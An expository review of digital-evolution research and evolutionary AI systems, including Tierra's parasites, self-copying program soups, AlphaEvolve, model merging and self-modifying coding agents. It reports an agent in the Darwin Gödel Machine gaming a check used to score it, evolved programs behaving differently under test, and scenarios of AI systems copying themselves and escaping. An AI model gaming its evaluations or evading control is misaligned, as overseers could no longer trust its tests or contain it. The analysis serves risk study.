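Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, built the best known of these worlds around 1990 and named it Tierra. It is a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block of memory. Other programs can read and run the instructions in that block but can't overwrite them. The simulator gives each program a short turn on the processor. Programs therefore compete for memory and processor time.

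Ray wrote the first program by hand. This "ancestor" is 80 instructions long and only reproduces. It finds the labels that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length from their positions, and requests a free block of memory of that size. It then copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy, which takes its own turns on the processor. When programs fill 80 percent of the memory, a routine that Ray called the reaper begins to delete them. It generally removes the oldest first, but it removes programs that make many errors sooner. The simulator causes mutations by flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it also flips bits across the whole memory at a lower rate.

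Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, shows how a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The flip turns the label on the ancestor's copying routine into the label for the end of the program. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. However, a Tierra program that looks for a label also searches the memory around it. The offspring find the copying routine of a neighbour and run that instead. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, or roughly ten generations of the ancestor. Other types followed:

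| Program | Length (instructions) | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own routine; the 45-instruction parasite dies out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Gets around the resistance and coexists with the 79-instruction host |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Uses its own routine, and also captures the processors of parasites |
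| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures the processor as one passes it to the next |

When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine ends by jumping into the hyperparasite's own code instead of returning control to the parasite. That code overwrites the position and length that the parasite had stored for itself, so the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs and then the cheats evolved. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or about 17 hours at the speed Ray gives for the larger computers he used.

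Parasitism therefore needs neither intelligence nor intent, but it does need a way for one program to use another. Tierra had one because Ray let programs run each other's code. He also supplied the first self-copying program, the service that allocates memory and the instruction that splits off a copy. AI agents that share tools, memory or a computing account might be able to use each other in a similar way, but Tierra does not show how an AI system would start copying itself.

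In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. This was his most urgent reason for confining them to a simulated machine. He added that real machine code might be too fragile to evolve much, but language models weaken that protection because they can now rewrite working code.

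### Avida

Programs in Avida, a later system, have less access to each other because each one occupies its own cell of a grid and has its own protected memory. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) explains that Avida also checks whether a program has carried out a logic operation on the numbers it receives, and gives it more processor time if it has. Avida's designers can thus choose which abilities to reward besides reproduction, whereas Tierra's programs gained only by reproducing better.

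Parasites can't arise in Avida as they did in Tierra. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, free-living programs can't evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living programs. Instead, researchers add parasites as a separate kind of program. They can therefore use Avida to study what parasites do to their hosts, but not how likely parasites are to appear.

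In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), 50 populations of host programs evolved with parasites and 50 without. A host obtained resources by performing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions brought no more resources than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared a function, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. The hardest function, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal, and the shortest program for it needs nearly 20 precisely coordinated instructions. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none without.

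Zaman and colleagues traced the difference to what they call the parasites' memory. Individual parasites came to perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had already abandoned. A host could then escape only by moving to a function, usually a harder one, that few parasites performed. When the researchers froze the mix of parasites halfway through, hosts ended up less complex than when both kept evolving. Parasites died out in 12 of the 50 runs.

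This result is relevant to the claim that imperfect control leads to resistance, because the parasites acted on hosts much as a changing set of filters would act on AI systems. The hosts became more complex without any reward for complexity. But they were reproducing throughout, and they had thousands of generations to evolve ways to escape the parasites.

Designers overlook things even in a world as controlled as Avida. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes Avida programs that evolved an unintended way to duplicate their entire genomes through a detail of the reproduction mechanism.

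### Self-copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could arise without anyone writing it. They started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes in a very simple programming language. The simulator repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result as one program and split it again. While the combined program ran, either half could overwrite the other. The simulator did not reward any behaviour, and it never copied a program itself.

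Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs. They took over in about half of runs when the team switched off random mutation and fixed the pairings in advance. The team concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, and that random mutation played a minor part.

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a Google team that shares two members with the first, revised that conclusion. They built a detector that recognises a self-copier when it first appears, before it has spread. In the interacting soup, the first one appeared after an average of 5 million programs had been tested, compared with 29 million for purely random strings. But when the researchers made half of the bytes valid instructions, random strings needed only 450,000, and one further adjustment cut this to 94,000. Interaction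 therefore isn't an especially good way to find self-copiers, although they can't spread without it. These faster searches depended on people knowing which bytes a self-copier was likely to need.

Self-copiers also arise more easily in languages that allow shorter ones. In a variant of the programming language Forth that allows a one-byte self-copier, self-copiers took over in nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier that the 2024 team could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared in billions of executions. A language model's weights take up billions of bytes, so a working copy is very unlikely to assemble itself by chance. If AI systems start to copy themselves, it will be because people built systems with the necessary skills.

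A working self-copier often fails to spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a single hand-written one into a soup of random programs, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs. Other programs can overwrite a lone copy before it multiplies. An AI system with only one or two copies running would be similarly vulnerable, so a first escape could easily die out, and several escapes would be more worrying than one.

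### When copying and problem-solving evolve together

Commercial AI has to do useful work, but the programs in the random soup did not. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), also from Google, added this requirement in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. The programs were divided among 32 grids, each with its own polynomial to compute, such as a quadratic. Passing a test on three inputs raised a program's probability of interacting with another from 0.3 to as much as 1. Passing did not copy the program, so it still needed its own way to reproduce. About 5 percent of interactions were with a partner drawn from the whole population, which let code move between grids.

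Over a million rounds, both self-copying and problem-solving evolved from random bytes. The earliest self-copiers needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later ones used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes to reproduce and could use the rest for the task. These compact self-copiers took over even when the researchers removed the tasks, because they survived mutation better, but they took over much faster when the tasks were present.

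For comparison, the researchers also ran populations in which the simulator copied the programs. These populations solved more of the hard tasks than the self-copying ones, because their programs could use all 32 bytes for computation and reproduction never went wrong. The finding may not hold for larger programs, where a copying routine would take up a negligible share of the space, but it doesn't support the idea that developers would need self-copying AI to get better AI.

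The most suggestive result came when the researchers added a penalty for programs that took many steps to pass their test. In a minority of simulations, programs evolved to behave differently under test. One of the processor's registers (small storage slots) held the task's input during a test, usually a number above zero, but always held zero during an interaction. Some programs checked this register and stopped early if it was not zero, which saved steps in the test without affecting their reproduction. They still had to give correct answers, so they were not cheating. But if 32 bytes of code can evolve to distinguish a test from an interaction, an AI system's behaviour under test could become a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere even if the system had no intention to deceive.

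### The error threshold

Copying errors supply variation, but too many of them destroy what selection has built. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in the 1970s. Suppose that a variant makes s copies for every copy its rivals make, that it is L instructions long, and that each instruction has a probability u of being miscopied. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. If any error removes the advantage, the variant persists only if

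s(1 − u)^L > 1

If a program is 80 instructions long, like Tierra's ancestor, and each instruction has a 0.001 chance of being miscopied, about 92 percent of copies are perfect. To persist, a variant must therefore copy itself at least 1.08 times as fast as its rivals. If half of all copies contain a mutation, it must be more than twice as fast. Ray found that Tierra's populations often died out at about that mutation rate, and that they improved fastest, without dying out, when about one individual in four mutated per generation.

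The threshold hardly constrains the copying of AI files. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is 160 billion bits long. For a variant with an 8 percent advantage, the formula would allow about one error in every 2 trillion bits. Ordinary software can make fewer errors than that by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the copy with that of the original and copying again if they differ. The formula's limit is also too strict, because most single-bit errors in a model's weights would do no noticeable harm.

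Such accurate copying produces no variation. In Tierra, mutation during copying could affect about one copy in 13, whereas a thousand copies of a model file will normally be identical. Differences between AI systems have to come from deliberate changes by people or AI systems, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting code. That makes variation in AI less frequent than in Tierra but much more likely to be useful. It also lets people control variation in a way they can't with bacteria, provided that they make the changes themselves.

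Copying errors could matter again if an agent rewrites what it passes on instead of duplicating the file. If an agent summarised 20 notes for its successor, with a 5 percent chance of garbling each one, only 36 percent of successors would receive all 20 intact. If the agent's success depended on having all 20 notes, it would need to leave about 2.8 times as many successors as its rivals to persist.

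### Why digital evolution levels off

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), artificial evolution usually begins with a burst of adaptation and then stagnates, because the population settles on a solution that no small change improves. Ray saw this when he set up Tierra to favour short programs. In each run, the programs shrank to a minimum length and stayed there, but different runs stopped at different lengths, such as 22, 27 and 30 instructions. The 22-instruction program reproduced in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, but it never appeared in the runs that stopped at 27 or 30.

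Part of the cause is that these worlds are small. In Zaman and colleagues' experiment, Avida's hosts could not evolve anything harder than EQU because it was the hardest of the nine functions on offer. Cicala and colleagues say their 32-byte limit restricts how complex solutions can become. But more space or a larger population does not guarantee progress. When they devoted an entire population, 32 times as many programs as one grid held, to a single task, these isolated populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Linked grids did far better, since solutions to easy tasks could spread and serve as starting points for harder ones.

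Parasites are another possible remedy. In the simple host-parasite model in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019), complexity rose quickly under many conditions and seemed to have no limit, but in some cases it collapsed, apparently when one side stopped keeping pace with the other. These claims are hard to compare because researchers don't fully agree on what counts as open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that some measures of it make sense only in Avida.

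The latest experiments have not solved the problem. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, ran more than a million generations in a system with no built-in score for success. Evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs, so a score isn't necessary to keep evolution going. But complexity still plateaued, even when organisms could alter their own surroundings. Sharma found early signs that structures began to diversify when the system also protected separate species, but more runs are needed to confirm this.

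These plateaus are evidence against the larger claim that evolvable AI could become a new form of life that keeps growing more complex by itself, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it could do harm. AI systems would evolve in a much richer environment than Tierra's 60,000 instructions of memory. A harmful replicator also doesn't need to keep improving. Tierra's first parasite was shorter and simpler than its host, and a single flipped bit produced it.

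## Experiments that breed prompts, code and models

Tierra's programs varied through random errors, most of which were useless or fatal. Language models have since given researchers a much better source of variation. Researchers have used them, and other kinds of evolutionary search, to improve prompts, computer code and even whole models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite several of these experiments to support their claim. The experiments show that selection works well on parts of AI systems, but people arranged the selection in every case.

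### How the loop works

Most of these experiments repeat the same few steps:

1. A person supplies a starting candidate, such as a simple program that works badly, and an automatic way to score candidates.
2. The system picks one or more of the better candidates so far.
3. A language model reads them and writes a changed version.
4. The scorer tests the new version, and the system stores it if it is good enough.
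5. The system returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes such a system working on mathematical problems. It compares the model's role to mutation and calls the scorer the "fitness function". A candidate's chance of leaving descendants depends on this scorer, which the user typically provides.

A language model can base its changes to a program on what the code is for and how earlier versions scored, whereas random mutation is as likely to alter a comma as a formula. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an older version, which classified 79.6 percent of images correctly, and the current one, which reached 86.2 percent. The model proposes a larger network and a training method that should help with images the classifier hasn't seen. Random edits would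 be very unlikely to produce the larger network, because it requires consistent changes to several lines.

A model's proposals may all resemble what it learned in training, so the builders of these systems add variety. They can vary the wording of the prompts at random, use more than one model, or keep partly separate sub-populations.

### From learning rules to prompts

Programmers bred programs for decades before language models could help. A late example is AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project that made random edits to short programs. According to The Brighter Side of News, evolution built these programs from basic mathematical operations alone and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. The project is relevant here because the definition of evolvable AI includes learning rules among the things that can evolve. However, AutoML-Zero mostly found methods that people already knew, and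 people chose the tasks used to score the programs.

EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, both from 2023, applied evolution to prompts. In EvoPrompt, a language model combines and rewords the better prompts in a population, and the system keeps those that score best on sample tasks. Promptbreeder does this for prompts that get a model to reason step by step. It also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to rewrite a prompt, such as by shortening it or adding a hint. An instruction survives if the prompts it produces do well, so the population can become better at producing useful variants.

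Biologists would call this the evolution of evolvability, and it seems to help. AlphaEvolve, a later system, can evolve its own prompting instructions in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off in a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the results got worse. But Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolved only text, which someone then had to decide to use, and neither changed the weights of the model that did the rewriting.

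### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is among the best documented of these systems. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with only thousands of samples. It also does better as the underlying model improves, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger models. Each new generation of language models should therefore make this kind of evolution more efficient, even if the evolutionary loop stays the same.

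The user marks the parts of a program that may change and writes a function that gives each version one or more scores. For each new candidate, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. One of Google's Gemini language models then writes the edits. In 2025 the system used a fast model for most proposals and a stronger, slower one for occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve runs the tests that need the least computation first, so most failures use little computing time.

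The database prevents one early success from taking over by keeping good programs of different kinds and dividing the population into "islands" that evolve partly on their own. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, gives program length and complexity as examples of the differences the database preserves. In that work, only correct programs with high scores return to the database.

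AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer than 49 that works for ordinary numbers and also extends to larger matrices. The saving grows when the method is used repeatedly on blocks within blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which split this way five times, AlphaEvolve's method takes about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

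AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The successful version needed 15 mutations, which changed, among other things, how the program started its search, how it measured its errors and how much random noise it added. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. For example, it raised the record for the "kissing number" in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one at the same time, from 592 to 593.

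To test whether evolution was responsible or a good model would have found these answers anyway, the team gave the model the same starting program every time, so that no candidate could build on an earlier one. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, so heredity contributed to the original results. The evidence is limited to two problems and three runs per setting, but direct comparisons like this are rare in the field.

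### AlphaEvolve on Google's own computers

Google also applied AlphaEvolve to systems it uses to run and train AI. The table shows what AlphaEvolve tried to improve and how people checked the results.

| Task | Score | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator fed with past workloads | Recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average | Test on recent workloads it had not seen, then measurements in use |
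| Matrix code used to train Gemini | Running time on real chips | Code 23 percent faster on average; Gemini's training time down 1 percent | Test on matrix sizes kept out of the search |
| Attention code (a core calculation in language models) | Running time | Main part 32 percent faster; surrounding steps 15 percent faster | Automatic tests on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Chip area and power use | Unnecessary bits removed | Validation by the chip's designers |

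The circuit result is the weakest, since Google's other design tools independently found the same improvement. The training result has attracted more attention because a Gemini model helped speed up the training of Gemini. Novikov and colleagues describe such gains as moderate and say it would take months before the gains could improve the next version of AlphaEvolve. If each round took six months and saved another 1 percent, training would be about 18 percent shorter after ten years. An explosive feedback loop would need much larger savings or much shorter rounds.

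Faster training isn't heredity either, because the next Gemini model doesn't inherit a trait from the model that wrote the code. Engineers could have used the saved time to train any other model.

### Results since 2025

In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had since improved Spanner, Google's large database system, so that it writes 20 percent less data to storage for each request. The same work suggested ways to cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 percent. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models. Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), two Google Cloud product managers.

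In March 2026 AlphaEvolve also raised the lower limits for five Ramsey numbers, as *Google gây sốc* on the Vietnamese news site Znews reported. The Ramsey number R(4,15) is the smallest number of guests at which every party must include either four people who all know each other or fifteen who are all strangers. Nobody knows its exact value. AlphaEvolve raised its lower limit from 158 to 159, and those for R(3,13), R(3,18), R(4,13) and R(4,14) by one each. The old records had stood for 6 to 20 years. The search algorithms that AlphaEvolve evolved for 28 Ramsey numbers fell into four groups, some with random starting points and others with elaborate algebraic structures.

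Most of these figures come from Google, which sells access to the system, but open-source successors provide some independent evidence that the method works. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems when all three had the same budget. It achieved strong results at low cost with open-weight models, so groups without their own frontier model can run this kind of search. This opens breeding to many more people, who may use it for different purposes.

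### Breeding whole models

Evolution can work on a model's weights as well as on smaller things like code and prompts. Model merging combines existing models into a new one without further training, so it takes little compute. In the simplest form, each weight in the merged model is a weighted average of the parents' weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, and the recipe gives the first parent a 25 percent share, the merged weight is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. The share can differ from layer to layer, so there are far too many possible recipes to try by hand.

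The Japanese company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a recipe for merging models. *Evolutionary Model Merge*, a summary by the AI education site DAIR.AI, describes two ways the recipes could vary. They could change each parent model's share of the merged weights, or the path that data takes through the model, for example through some layers of one parent and then some of another. Sakana merged a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics, and the result could solve mathematical problems in Japanese, a combination of abilities that no single parent had.

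In the summary, "unrelated" describes the parents' skills. Averaging weights requires models with the same structure, and it usually works only if they descend from the same base model. Merging is therefore more like crossing two breeds of dog than crossing a dog with a cat. Each candidate was a new mixture of the original parents, so the recipe passed from one generation to the next, rather than the merged model.

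Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since made the method easier to use with *Mergenetic*, a software library that runs evolutionary merging on consumer graphics cards. Its users can score merged models on more than 8,000 ready-made tasks and measures, or write their own. Merging is therefore technically easy for the public, but how much this affects which models spread has to be observed.

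Adapters are so small that they are even easier to pass around. The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes GENOME, a system that applies evolutionary operations directly to the weights in adapters. *MergeRepair* found that merging adapters trained for different programming tasks could help a model repair faulty code, but when the researchers merged the adapters one after another, success depended on the order. Inherited parts can therefore interfere with each other, much as genes can when they arrive in a new genome.

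### Would AI evolve faster than organisms?

Steels has called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. He and his co-authors think that AI could inherit learned changes, exchange parts between lineages, and find and borrow useful code. The experiments support some of these claims more strongly than others.

*Instrumental succession*, an article on the transfer of agency to AI, explains that learned changes can become heritable through Lamarckian inheritance or, less directly, through the Baldwin effect. In the Baldwin effect, learning a behaviour helps some individuals survive, and selection then favours genes that make it easier to learn, until it becomes partly innate. The article compares the training of language models to both processes, because habits that people learned and wrote down become built into the model.

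AlphaEvolve gives a clearer case of Lamarckian inheritance. In many of its mathematical searches, each new program received the best solution that an earlier program had acquired while it ran, then had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that made large gains from a poor start tended to do well early on, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. This shows that AI systems can pass on acquired results and profit from them. The team did not compare this method with a search in which every program started from nothing, so we don't know how much it sped up evolution. The team also suggested training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve had achieved, which would store the gains in the models' weights, but in 2025 this was only a proposal.

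Inherited learning can also do harm. If the environment changes, what a parent learned may be wrong for its offspring, which would have done better to start afresh. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) studies this problem in robots. The problem matters less in mathematics, where a better arrangement of spheres stays better, than it would for an AI system facing changing defences.

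The evidence is strongest for the exchange of parts. Sakana's model acquired mathematical skill from another lineage without further training, which no animal can do. But people chose the parent models, and merging requires models to share some structure, which limits how widely they can exchange parts.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that an AI system that adapts public software resembles a cancer, which reuses programs for growth and development already in its host's genome. Language models do borrow code in this way. The program that found the 48-step matrix method, for example, included several standard machine-learning techniques that Gemini had learned in training and added where they were useful. But the claim also covers functions that would help a system survive or replicate. The scoring in these experiments did not reward such functions, so that part of the claim is still untested.

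Speed also depends on how long it takes to score a candidate. A lineage can go through 15 mutations in 15 minutes if scoring takes a minute, but it needs almost four years if scoring requires a three-month training run, even if every mutation succeeds at the first attempt. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test one candidate, and Novikov and colleagues warn that such long tests slow evolution unless many machines share the work. So evolution can be extremely fast for prompts and short programs, and fairly fast for merges and adapters, but it would be slow for frontier models trained from scratch.

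### What people still decide

All of these are breeder cases, because people chose the goal, wrote or selected the scorer, supplied the starting material and began each run. Their part was often substantial. External mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who worked with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months refining what they asked for, because they discovered hidden requirements only after seeing the first results.

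The candidates also had no influence over their own reproduction. The formula that assigns jobs in Google's data centres is a few lines long, and it can't copy itself, hide from a test or persuade an engineer to keep it. We therefore can't learn from these experiments whether selection would make AI systems selfish. They do show that scorers must be designed carefully. In the matrix search, Novikov and colleagues rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before scoring it, because a method that was only approximately right might otherwise have passed as a discovery.

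The need for a scorer also limits what can evolve. AlphaEvolve works in mathematics and computing because a program can check the answers, and its builders excluded tasks that require experiments by hand. Many things people want from AI, such as sound advice or a good scientific hypothesis, have no automatic test. One solution is to let language models do the scoring. AlphaEvolve can already use them to judge qualities such as a program's simplicity, though its builders had not optimised it for this.

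Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that fixed benchmarks soon become outdated and that human evaluation can't keep up as systems grow, so they want automatic evaluation to guide the whole process. This would remove the limit on what can evolve, but it would also weaken the breeder's control. Another model would judge the candidates, and selection would favour any that benefited from its errors. People could still stop the run or change the judge if they noticed those errors.

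In AlphaEvolve, the model that writes the variants stays the same throughout a run, no matter how much the variants improve. But when an agent edits its own code, each improvement can also change how it makes the next one.

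## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, described the ideal self-editing program decades ago and called it a Gödel machine. It would search for changes to its own code and make one only after proving that it would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for a modern AI system. Even a change that looks clearly useful, such as giving a coding agent an extra testing tool, may only confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with testing. It also kept a population of agents instead of one.

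### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system begins with one simple coding agent. A language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the decisions, and the agent's code gives the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and rewrites files. Each round then produces one new agent:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own past tests and proposes a feature that it lacks.
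3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

The program is more likely to pick parents with high scores and few children, though every agent keeps some chance of being picked. A simplified version of the rule would divide each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four children would then get a weight of 10, and one that solves 30 percent and has one child would get 15, so the program would pick the weaker agent more often.

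Natural selection has no such rule to hold back successful parents. The archive also keeps every agent it accepts, so no lineage can wipe out the others the way Tierra's hyperparasites wiped out the parasites. The procedure is closer to nature in selecting for the capacity to self-modify as well as for high scores, because an agent that can no longer edit code leaves no descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the run, it rose to 38 percent, so part of the gain on those tasks was probably specific to them.

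The improvements were ordinary engineering. Later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and replace one passage instead of rewriting the whole file. They made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. They also took earlier attempts into account when making new ones.

These features still worked after the researchers changed the model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. A lineage of scaffolds can therefore outlast the model it evolved with. The features also transferred between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the first agent.

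Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so improvements to the agents did not improve how later changes were made. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the program kept only the latest working version, and a bad change made further progress harder. The full system outscored both on both benchmarks. The second comparison matters more for evolvable AI because it tests a population against a single agent that overwrites itself. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why the population did better. Its ancestors from rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents, but the system could keep building on them because they stayed in the archive.

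One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, producing roughly one new agent every four hours, and the language model fees were significant. The best agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but it did not match the best commercial agents of the time.

The language model never changed, and the agents couldn't edit the researchers' rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave changes to both for future work, including agents that rewrite their own model's training script. They ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent still gamed a check used to score it, and that the developers discovered this from the archive's record of changes. If nobody had read the record, selection by score would have favoured that agent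 as a parent.

### Agents that change while they work

The Darwin Gödel Machine has to test each new agent before building on it. Other projects let one agent revise itself as it works. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts that researchers change: the model, its prompts, memory and tools, the workflow, and the way several agents communicate. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) explains that changes outside the model have become especially popular for agents built on commercial models, because developers can use those models but can't access their weights.

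In Continual Harness, the project that Rana and Singh cited, the prompt holds the agent's current strategy and hypotheses, and the memory holds facts and possible rules. Skills are short, reusable programs, and subagents handle particular subtasks. From time to time, a separate language model call, the Refiner, rereads the record of the run and corrects all four parts without restarting the game.

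Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a test on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which hide their rules from the player. The agent scored 20.54 percent at a cost of $774, while a rival scaffold called Hermes, using the same Gemini model, scored 8.25 percent and cost $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but the score rewards finishing levels in fewer moves. On completed levels, Continual Harness needed about 1.5 times as many moves as a human, and Hermes about 15 times. The difference came largely from reuse, since 62 percent of Continual Harness's actions came from saved skills, whereas Hermes kept writing similar scripts and throwing them away. Each game ran only once and the two scaffolds had different stopping limits, so the exact gap in scores is uncertain.

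Earlier tests used the video games Pokémon Red and Emerald. The agent began without memories or special tools and completed the early and middle stages of both games about as efficiently as it did with a scaffold that people had built for them. These results are weaker evidence of learning, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about Pokémon. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested a different agent on Pokémon Red and on Pokémon Brown, a fan-made version. The agent passed several milestones in Red but never left the starting town in Brown. Frontier models could recall nearly all the steps needed to finish the classic games, but less than 30 percent of those for the fan-made ones.

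In these tests the agent changed only its scaffold, but Rana and Singh note that Continual Harness can also combine such changes with updates to the model during the same run. What the agent learned from the game would then be stored in the model's weights and included in any later copy of the model.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. Gödel Agent alters its own program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds and changes its tools during a programming task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine works with a population, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but measures the productivity of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness, because an agent with a mediocre score can still have productive descendants.

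The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to modify itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This makes it harder for people to predict how later versions will change, but people can still act as breeders by using an outside test to select which versions survive.

Some designers instead restrict what an agent may change. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the agent can save skills, facts and instructions for later sessions, but it can't rewrite its basic prompt. The software records the reason for each edit and can restore an earlier version. Such a record would also help people trace a lineage, if the agent can't tamper with it.

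### Models that train themselves

Some systems change their own weights, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes three. A model called Absolute-Zero sets itself programming problems and learns by trying to solve them. AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks to train an agent. SEAgent, which operates a computer, looks for the steps where its recent attempts failed and concentrates its training there. Each system produces its own training material, but researchers wrote the training procedure, so the learning rules don't evolve.

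A self-rewarding model writes several answers to each question, scores them itself, and then trains on the resulting preferences. This removes the need for human graders or an automatic test. The model does part of the selecting, although it selects among its own answers rather than among rival models.

When a model grades its own answers and trains on those it accepts, the errors it can't detect limit how much it can improve. In a hypothetical case, 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and it can detect half of those errors. It discards 10 wrong answers and trains on the other 90, of which 10, or about 11 percent, are still wrong. If the next version makes the remaining errors at the same rate, more rounds won't remove them unless training also makes the model better at detecting errors. An independent test that caught every error would avoid this problem.

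*Agentic Evolution*, a 2026 survey of roughly 300 papers, finds that agent systems without human selection report their strongest results where there is a deterministic test independent of the system. Without such a test, self-grading and indirect measures bring diminishing returns and can make a system worse over repeated rounds.

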